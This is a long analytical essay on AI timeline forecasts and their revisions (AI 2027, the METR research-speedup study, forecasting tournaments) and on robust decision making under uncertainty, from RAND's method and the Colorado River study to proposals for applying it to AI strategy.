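| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
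| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel, November | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
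| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

Most of these rows describe different events, so the gaps between them overstate the disagreement. Kokotajlo's two estimates are the easiest to compare. In the spring he gave a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by 2028. In November he and his co-authors gave 35–65% to nearly the same milestone before 2028 begins. Patel's change is also large, since earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Erdil has moved less. His earlier median for the full automation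 of remote work was 2045.

The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's revision was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the combined score of Anthropic's models on a set of tests had risen by roughly 29 points a year since October 2025, about 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

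METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, as 凤凰网 reports. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be too small to justify much of a revision. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its study omits the evidence for this. The AI Futures Project also relied on simple extrapolations of other trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for AI that can replace human researchers.

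Patel was also impressed by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and that an AI that tries thousands of well-defined ideas could find many that help.

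Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether, after that, AI systems could keep improving themselves on a fixed stock of computer chips, fast enough to make ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it a more than 50% chance. According to Patel's summary of their discussion, they agreed that 20% and 50% are not hugely different and that either is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

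### How far the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, are among the few forecasters who have published enough of their past estimates for readers to see how they changed. The medians below are for AGI, which they define as AI at the level of top experts, and come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

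| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's 20-year jump within 2020 is partly an artefact of comparing different measures. The first figure is a rough inference from the 40% chance he gave to human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the second is the date by which he saw a 50% chance of a "point of no return". His later forecasts were steadier. He expected AGI in four to five years in December 2022, and in about five years in January 2026.

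Lifland's median wait for AGI fell from 39 years to nine in less than five years. He revised his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he reacted too slowly to the evidence. As the previous section explained, a forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to guess the direction of the next revision. Without any news, the median should drift slightly later, because each year that passes without AGI removes the earliest dates from the distribution. Lifland says he was slow partly because he used to discount early dates, on the grounds that people who go into AI safety are more likely than others to believe in them. In 2022 he found that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two standard tests.

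Larger groups also shortened their forecasts. Ord notes that the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the expected wait for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

The revisions of 2026 went in both directions within a few months. In January the AI Futures Project's dates were later than they had been a year before. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that fully replaces a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models could complete longer programming tasks than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had become only slightly earlier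 and that better modelling had left them "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later they accepted METR's evidence that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The mismatch could be due to chance or to an error by METR, but the forecast covered only three months and came from a group known for predicting early dates.

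Readers can also misjudge how far a forecast has moved. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for dangerous AI. They compared the year he had once thought most likely with the output of a new model that used Lifland's median inputs, not Kokotajlo's. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year, so part of the reported delay came from switching measures. Kokotajlo's own median had moved later by about two and a half years since the previous April.

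Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly false by mid-2027. It also forecast that by early 2027 AI would speed up research engineering at the leading companies by a factor of about two. If METR is right, the speedup may already be larger than that, because making a company's overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast requires making its employees much more than 1.7 times as productive.

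### Predicting the next year

Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked soon after they are made, so they have a track record. An online survey that opened at the end of 2024 asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median answers with the actual results.

| Measure | Level at time of survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
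| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

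The forecasts of benchmark scores were good, except on Cybench. People who answered late had an easier task than it appears from the table, because OpenAI's o3 model had by then raised the best score to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. OpenAI had rated as medium the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. The median forecaster gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise that rating to high, and it did. But forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

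These forecasters already expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Forecasters with more conventional views have done worse on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, who were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension,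 according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

*Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. The panel may again underestimate AI progress, because its median forecasts for AI's performance on research and programming tests are low. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60% of one very hard set of programming problems by 2030. The institute hopes to identify the most accurate panellists and then look at what they believe about other questions.

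That plan works only if people who predict next year well also predict arrival dates well, and there is little sign of this so far. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that this can happen because people expect AGI late for different reasons. Some think test scores will rise slowly, while Erdil thinks high scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do real jobs. Erdil and Lifland could therefore agree about every test in the table and still predict arrival dates for AGI that are many years apart. Their disagreement is more about revenue and how much research AI does without help, which forecasters have less experience predicting.

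### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* combines four quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters with other analyses from Metaculus. It finds that bots are more accurate than members of the public, nearly as accurate as the combined forecast of Metaculus users, and less accurate than the best professionals. The feature most closely linked to success among the winning bots was a cap that stopped them from giving extremely high or low probabilities.

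People disagree about when AI will overtake professional forecasters. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, has pointed to results from the institute's own test, ForecastBench, by which AI would match top human forecasters in roughly a year if the trend continued. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of a survey on this question made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI than the full report did.

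Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. An official could upload confidential documents, ask exactly the question that matters and receive a full explanation. AI could also answer thousands of conditional questions that would bore human experts, such as how much each of several safeguards would reduce the risk of a cyberattack.

This would make forecasts about the next year or two much cheaper, but it would help less with arrival dates. Bots, like people, can learn from questions that resolve, and no question about the arrival of transformative AI has resolved yet. Producing more forecasts also wouldn't help if they all relied on the same wrong assumption about how AI progresses.

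### Whether the money has bought better decisions

Accurate forecasts can still be useless if nobody acts on them. Marcus Abramovitch, the former top-ranked Manifold player, sees little return on the nearly $100 million spent on forecasting. He accepts that funders should sometimes make risky bets in the hope of a few large successes, but thinks they should stop when the successes fail to come. Other charities can point to results such as hens out of cages or about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. He argues that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but much of the money has gone to platforms and software. He suspects that forecasting survives because it is an enjoyable game that feels like work, since someone who moves a market's estimate from 57% to 53% can believe they have made the world better informed.

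Abramovitch wrongly listed the Swift Centre, which applies forecasting to organisations' decisions, among the groups that had received millions of dollars in funding. A member of the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from projects for clients. Abramovitch said he had added up figures from the funder's spreadsheets and promised to correct the post. The member still agreed with much of his argument, including that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. In the member's view, funders had neglected helping institutions use forecasts, which the centre says it has done for leading AI companies and a British minister's team.

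Rosenberg's reply defends a narrower activity, since most of his institute's money has paid for research on AI. He would compare the institute with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose effects are also hard to measure. Besides the confidential cases, he points to research that Coefficient Giving commissioned for its own grant decisions, and to citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and other documents that policymakers read.

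He also conceded that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress had left him "underwhelmed", and he thought it would help much more to identify which experts to trust. He acknowledged that too few of his panellists expect AI to transform society for the panel to test that view properly against its rivals, and that forecasts need detailed research that often doesn't exist. The whole field's effect was far from what he had long hoped for.

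Other people in the discussion questioned whether influence is a benefit. One pointed out that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%. If that is much too low, advice based on it could make AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that his work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts tend to agree. Another participant, who runs a prediction platform for social scientists, knew of no randomised trial testing whether forecasts improve decisions and was working on one.

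The public evidence shows that influential people read forecasts, but it includes only one decision that an outsider can trace to them, Coefficient Giving's call for better AI tests, and the tournament was only part of the reason for that. It includes no case in which anyone has measured a better outcome. Confidentiality may explain some of this lack of evidence. Rosenberg says his funders have seen the private cases, but nobody else can check them. Abramovitch's argument also has a gap, because the $100 million paid for platforms, training and software on every kind of question. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence of what a well-designed study of AI timelines would achieve.

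Lifland, who helps run the yearly AI forecasting survey, does not expect its individual predictions to help with important decisions. The survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and who predicts it best. Lifland spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and called the decision to do so borderline. He finds detailed scenarios such as AI 2027 more promising.

### AI 2027 and its critics

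In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the authors wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives readers something specific to check. The scenario's overall pace matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, but by publication his median had moved to 2028, a year later than the title.

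AI 2027 supported its story with a statistical model, which a blogger called titotal criticised in detail. Much of the criticism concerned the model's use of METR's "time horizon", which is the length of programming task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On an ordinary exponential curve, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The model gave weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

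This choice has a very large effect. Suppose the first doubling of task length takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, so the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, whether it starts from one minute or one day. titotal thought the authors had not justified such a curve. He also found that a graph they had shared on social media did not match the model, and that their forecast for RE-Bench scores was inconsistent with their forecast for time horizons.

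Lifland and his co-authors accepted several of these points. They apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve and agreed that the RE-Bench part might not belong in the model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. A year later, he and his colleagues still listed two "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons: nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers, and people who disagree about the superexponential curve get vastly different dates. The group added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

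The scenario itself has held up better than this history might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, while scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. Time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only two-thirds as fast as on the faulty graph. Then in November the project calculated from METR's study that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Titotal's objection still stands, because a poorly justified model can give roughly the right answer, but the model's faults alone are not enough to dismiss the scenario.

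titotal's larger conclusion was about action. He argued that people should stop promoting forecasts like AI 2027, because readers were making serious life decisions on the strength of "shoddy toy models". They should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid those that would do great harm if the forecast proved wrong.

A writer who works on AI governance accepted the technical criticism in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, and had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the model. But the writer argued that someone who ignores the forecast still relies on a model of the future, usually an unstated one in which little changes, and that nobody has checked that model either. Most people do almost nothing about AI, so in the writer's view a critic who worries about badly calibrated reactions should worry about that inaction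 first. The writer added that people can recover from most of the life decisions in question, such as saving less for a few years or leaving university to work on AI safety.

The reply is persuasive for individuals who would otherwise ignore AI, but weaker for organisations that speak in public. Abramovitch expects AI 2027's boldest predictions to fail even with twice the time, which would make AI safety advocates look as if they had cried wolf. Ord also expects some people to treat the scenario as discredited if 2027 passes quietly. Lifland is less worried, because he thinks many people will still give the authors some credit if AI does most of the work at leading companies by 2030 instead of 2027.

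The governance writer also doubted that plans robust to extreme uncertainty exist in AI policy, or that they would be any good. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to build up expertise first. A compromise could work badly in both cases. The sample fund avoids this problem because its Flexible plan ranks second whenever AI arrives. A real organisation would have to compare its options across many possible futures to find out whether it has such a plan.

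## Robust decision making: testing a plan against many futures

Analysts at RAND, a US policy research institute, developed robust decision making (RDM) around 2000. Analysts who use it simulate a plan under thousands of different assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and use what they find to design a plan that does acceptably under most of those assumptions.

Policy analysts more often "predict, then act". They first settle how likely each future is, then calculate which plan has the highest expected score, as the sample fund did. Anyone who rejects the probabilities can reject the ranking, and opponents of a plan can attack the forecast behind it without discussing the plan. RDM analysts instead start with a plan and ask under what conditions it would fail. They consider probabilities only at the end, if at all, when decision makers ask whether those conditions are likely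 enough to worry about. This way, people who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on a plan. Lempert (2025) describes the goal in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* as managing uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to remove it.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In April 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and a British task force set sail, sceptics challenged their modelling colleagues to predict the war. The modellers declined because they thought their simulations offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the model's predictions. RDM is one answer, because a model that cannot predict a war can still show that a plan will fail if, for example, the enemy's missiles work better than expected.

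### How an RDM study works

An RDM study begins by sorting the problem into four parts, which analysts abbreviate as XLRM.

| Part | Meaning | For the sample fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X: uncertainties | What the decision-maker cannot control | When AI arrives, how much other funders spend, whether governments act on advice |
| L: levers | What the decision-maker can choose | How much to spend now, what to spend it on, how much to hold back |
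| R: relationships | How choices and uncertainties together produce results | How long training takes, how fast work on today's models goes out of date |
| M: measures | What the decision-maker cares about | How far the risk from AI falls, what the work costs |

The fund's table of scores is a very small version of this, with one uncertainty, three settings of the levers and one measure. The table doesn't show the relationships behind its scores. A real study has to spell them out so that a computer can calculate the result of any plan in any future.

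The analysts then run the model across the whole range of uncertainties. Ten uncertainties with five possible values each give almost ten million futures, so analysts usually run a sample that covers the range as evenly, or with as much variety, as possible. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early example, in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and a search program picked out 1,611 varied futures consistent with past data. Projected mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten among them. Each run shows what would happen under one set of assumptions, and analysts don't have to believe those assumptions to learn from it. They use computers for this because people who reason about complex systems in their heads tend to ignore feedback and delays (Kwakkel and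 Haasnoot, 2019, *Supporting DMDU*).

Thousands of results are little use to a board until someone summarises them. In the next step, scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails. Two numbers measure how good the description is:

- **Coverage** is the share of all the plan's failures that fit the description.
- **Density** is the share of the futures fitting the description in which the plan fails.

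Suppose the fund tests Build in 1,000 futures and Build fails in 200. The description "AI arrives within four years" fits 250 futures, and Build fails in 160 of them. Coverage is 160/200, or 80%, and density is 160/250, or 64%. Adding "and other funders do not spend more" narrows the description to 150 futures, and Build fails in 135 of those. Density rises to 90%, but coverage falls to 67.5% because the narrower description misses 65 of the 200 failures.

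One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures. At each step, it trims a thin slice off the range of one uncertainty, choosing the slice whose removal raises density most. The analysts then choose where to stop, balancing density against coverage and keeping the description short enough to use.

A density of 90% means that Build failed in 90% of the simulated futures that meet those conditions. The analysts picked the futures for variety, not likelihood, so the density is not the probability that Build will fail under those conditions.

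Once people know where each plan fails, they can compare the plans. Robalino and Lempert drew a map with the probability of severe climate damage on one axis and the probability that markets would be slow to adopt new technology on the other. The tax alone did better only where both probabilities were low, and the combined policy did better where both were moderate or high. To use the map, a government only had to judge which region it was in, not estimate exact probabilities.

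The last step is to improve the plan and test it again. Analysts distinguish hedging actions, which help a plan cope with the conditions that threaten it, from shaping actions, which make those conditions less likely. The sample fund could hedge Build by keeping a few experienced researchers on call, and shape conditions by persuading other funders to spend more. Analysts also search for futures that would overturn their conclusion. Robalino and Lempert ran a search program for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found no plausible counterexample.

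### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's big dams, began a study of whether the river could meet demand until 2060. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how the method shaped the study. The Bureau first had RAND try RDM in a pilot, then adopted it for the main analysis.

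The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records and evidence of the ancient climate, and others came from climate models. The analysts ran each future through the Bureau's existing planning model, which simulates the river and 12 reservoirs month by month. One of the main tests was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would stay above 1,000 feet.

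Under existing management, Lake Mead was in danger when average flow at a key measuring point was below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought in which flow averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The historical record already contained such conditions, so planners could not dismiss the danger as a product of climate models. Another weakness, in the upper part of the basin, appeared only in projections of a changed climate.

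The study then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, water recycling and conservation. In each simulated future, a package's next measure began only when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set values. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year.

In follow-on work, Evan Bloom, one of the chapter's co-authors, compared plans of this kind with two fixed ones: carrying on as before, which did badly in dry futures, and building everything, which did badly in wet ones. The plans that responded to conditions were more balanced, but they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, and no plan was best in every future. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and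 the basin would need more drastic ones such as new pricing and water markets.

After the study, the basin's managers began developing the measures that carried the least regret. According to the environmental magazine Ensia, the study's technical work also helped guide policies for adapting to climate change. It will take decades to learn whether these changes to plans leave the basin better supplied. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) notes that the drought has lasted longer and been more severe than people expected. That supports testing plans against a wide range of flows, but it doesn't show that RDM is better than other ways of doing so.

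### Regret, and which futures to include

RDM analysts often compare plans by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. If AI arrives early, the sample fund's best plan is Sprint, with 60 points. Flexible scores 45, so its regret is 15. The same subtraction for every plan and arrival date gives these illustrative figures:

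| Plan | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Build | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Flexible | 15 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

A fund that wants the smallest worst-case regret chooses Flexible. This rule, called minimax regret, needs no probabilities, so two board members who put the chance of early arrival at 80% and 10% would get the same answer. If the fund applies its own probabilities, Flexible's average regret is 12.5 points. This equals the value of perfect foresight to the fund, because both figures measure how much it loses by choosing before it knows the date.

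If the board leaves out early arrival as too far-fetched, Build wins because it has no regret in either of the remaining futures. Choosing the range of futures is therefore a forecast, even though nobody on the board has written down a probability, because dropping the early column has the same effect as giving early arrival a probability of zero.

Choosing which futures to put in the table is a crude forecast, because each one is either included or left out. Build's 50 points of regret count against it just as heavily whether early arrival has a 30% chance or a 1% chance. A fund that maximised its expected score would switch to Build once the chance fell below about 25%. A board that uses minimax regret therefore still has to decide at least whether early arrival is likely enough to include.

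Regret is only one measure of robustness. Kwakkel and Haasnoot separate measures that judge a plan by its own results from measures, like regret, that compare it with a reference point such as the best plan available. The sample fund would choose Flexible if it wanted the best worst-case score, since Flexible never falls below 45 points, while Sprint can fall to 20 and Build to 10. But it would choose Build if it wanted the plan that is best in the most futures, which Build is in two out of three.

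The regret table also suggests how to improve the plan. Flexible does worst if AI arrives late, when Build does best. If scores rise and fall in proportion to spending, moving a tenth of the money from Flexible to Build would raise regret under early arrival from 15 to 18.5 and lower it under late arrival from 20 to 18. Worst-case regret would therefore fall from 20 to 18.5.

### Whether robustness needs probabilities after all

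*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as an alternative to maximising expected value under severe uncertainty. A robust satisficer decides what result would be good enough, then picks the plan that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad think the idea appeals mainly because a plan that is best if someone's best guess is right may be disastrous under other guesses that the evidence allows.

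Choosing the plan that does well enough in the widest range of futures may bring probabilities back in. Suppose that 45 points is good enough for the sample fund. Flexible reaches this in three futures, Build in two and Sprint in one. The fund would get the same ranking if it gave each future a one-third chance and ranked the plans by their chance of reaching 45 points. The count also depends on how the fund divides up the futures. If it split early arrival into "next year" and "the year after", Build would succeed in half of the futures instead of two-thirds, although nothing about the world had changed.

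If counting the futures in which a plan works is a way of estimating how likely it is to work, then robust satisficing is a form of expected value reasoning that uses probabilities nobody has defended. If it isn't, defenders of robustness have to explain why the count matters.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial solution, which is to test a plan against a set of probability distributions instead of a set of futures, and to prefer the plan whose expected score is good enough under most of the distributions. "Most" still requires some way of measuring the set. If exactly one distribution in the set were correct, that measure would amount to assigning each distribution a probability, and the average weighted by those probabilities is itself a single distribution. For example, giving equal weight to every possible distribution over the fund's three arrival dates produces an average of one-third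 for each date.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the set need not contain a correct distribution, though they are unsure how many people this reply will persuade. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, a rational person's beliefs should be vague too, and that the whole set represents those beliefs. If so, a measure of the set's size is not a probability. But writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that there are correct ones to know. The reply also fails for sets of futures, which most RDM studies use, because exactly one future will happen.

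Mogensen and Thorstad explain why a plan should have to be good enough under most distributions, rather than the best under most, by treating each distribution as a voter. In plurality voting, each distribution votes only for the plan that does best under it, while in approval voting it votes for every plan that does well enough. The table below applies both methods to the sample fund, giving equal weight to every possible distribution and counting an expected score of at least 50 as good enough.

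| Plan | Share of distributions that rank it best | Share that find it good enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | 14% | 13% |
| Build | 44% | 54% |
| Flexible | 42% | 83% |

Build narrowly wins the plurality vote. But if the fund lists two almost identical versions of Build and its voters split evenly between them, each version gets 22% and Flexible wins. In the approval vote, both versions keep about 54% and the result doesn't change. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to prefer approval voting, and so satisficing, because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

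The same argument counts against regret, the measure RDM researchers usually use to decide whether a plan is good enough. Suppose the fund gets a fourth option, a plan that scores 130 if AI arrives late and zero otherwise. The best score for late arrival is now 130, so Flexible's largest regret rises from 20 to 70, while Build's stays at 50. The fund would switch from Flexible to Build because of a plan it does not intend to choose.

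RDM researchers defend the use of regret by arguing that decision-makers do not want their choices to look foolish beside the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every plan would have zero regret even though the outcome was catastrophic.

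Someone has to choose the fixed threshold, though, and small changes to it can reverse the result. If the sample fund raised its threshold from 50 to 58, Flexible's share would fall from 83% to 5% and Build would win with 34%. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that other voting methods, which need no threshold, may be better than approval voting. The long-run results of decisions that relied on robust satisficing are not yet known, so its defenders cannot cite a track record.

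RDM is easier to defend as a way to find a plan's weak points than as a rule for choosing one, and its developers often present it that way. A board that maximises expected value has as much reason to know when Build fails as one that refuses to use probabilities.

### Attempts to apply RDM to AI

There seems to be no completed RDM study of AI strategy, although people have proposed some. Max Reddel, who specialises in AI governance, suggested building an agent-based model, a simulation in which actors such as governments, companies, civil society groups and users each follow their own rules. A program would then search tens of thousands of scenarios for policies that do well on several measures at once, without merging the measures into a single score. Reddel sketched how this might work for fairness in AI systems and for existential risk from AI, and described the sketches as very rough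 and preliminary.

A more recent proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum calls for an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures, so that AI policy institutes could test their strategies against them. A consultancy could adapt the model for each institute. The author recalls that the founding of OpenAI badly surprised people worried about AI risk, and wants organisations to have plans ready for such shocks. The author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance, but thought many institutes might lack the staff time to use it.

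RAND, where RDM began, has published much strategy work on AI, but the studies described below use scenarios, exercises and theory rather than thousands of simulated futures. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) introduced a report that presents eight scenarios for the geopolitical effects of AGI and examines how much those effects depend on whether AGI development is centralised. Eight scenarios can widen people's expectations, but they are too few for scenario discovery.

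Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six model strategies for the United States and identify several "no-regret" steps to start with. A no-regret action is one worth taking in every future the planners consider, so the label depends on which futures they list. For example, Build has no regret if early arrival is left off the sample fund's list. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can. Their approach is close in spirit to robust satisficing.

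RAND has also run exercises with people. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Participants had to respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Such exercises can expose problems that models leave out, such as two agencies each expecting the other to act. But all ten used the same scenario, so they tested the government's response in only one kind of future.

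*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, recommends a similar test: trying to write a plausible, concrete story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test, and that seeing where they fail helps to improve them. Each story covers only one future, which the writer imagines instead of using a model. Any organisation has the resources to try this, but a writer can easily overlook the futures in which a favourite policy fails.

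Some researchers apply the principle behind RDM without its computer modeling. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies should not depend on one forecast of AI progress up to 2030. It recommends tracking what AI can do, matching controls to levels of risk and revising those controls regularly.

Cook's test of the funding model with random inputs may be the closest anyone has come to an RDM analysis. Cook looked for the spending rate that did best on average, whereas an RDM analyst would have used the same runs to find the conditions in which that rate does badly.

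### The missing model

The Effective Altruism Forum proposal gives RDM full marks for tractability because it is a tried and tested method. That seems too optimistic, because the method needs a model, and nobody has a tested simulation of how AI development responds to policy.

The proposal's example is a team that prepares for the board game Othello by testing simple strategies, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, in billions of simulated games. The team can trust what it learns because the simulator contains all the rules of Othello. The Colorado planners were in a similar position. They did not know how much water would flow into the river, but they knew how reservoirs fill and empty, and the Bureau already relied on its model for long-term planning. Their deepest uncertainty was about external factors, the X in XLRM. With AI, the uncertainty extends to the relationships, the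 R, which makes simulated results harder to trust. Nobody knows how much an export control slows a rival's research, or how a company would behave if it thought it was a year from superintelligence.

Defenders of exploratory modelling reasonably reply that a model can be useful without predicting well. Robalino and Lempert's model could not predict emissions to within a factor of ten. But they required every simulated future to reproduce 50 years of data on economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies, and they allowed no technology to spread faster than any had in the past. Those limits ruled out many sets of assumptions. Modellers of AI policy have far less basis for such limits. Governments have tried few of the relevant policies, and a limit based on past rates of progress would exclude the sudden acceleration that many people most want to prepare for. If almost any assumption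 is allowed, a plan will fail in some simulated futures for almost any reason, and scenario discovery will mostly reflect what the modeller assumed.

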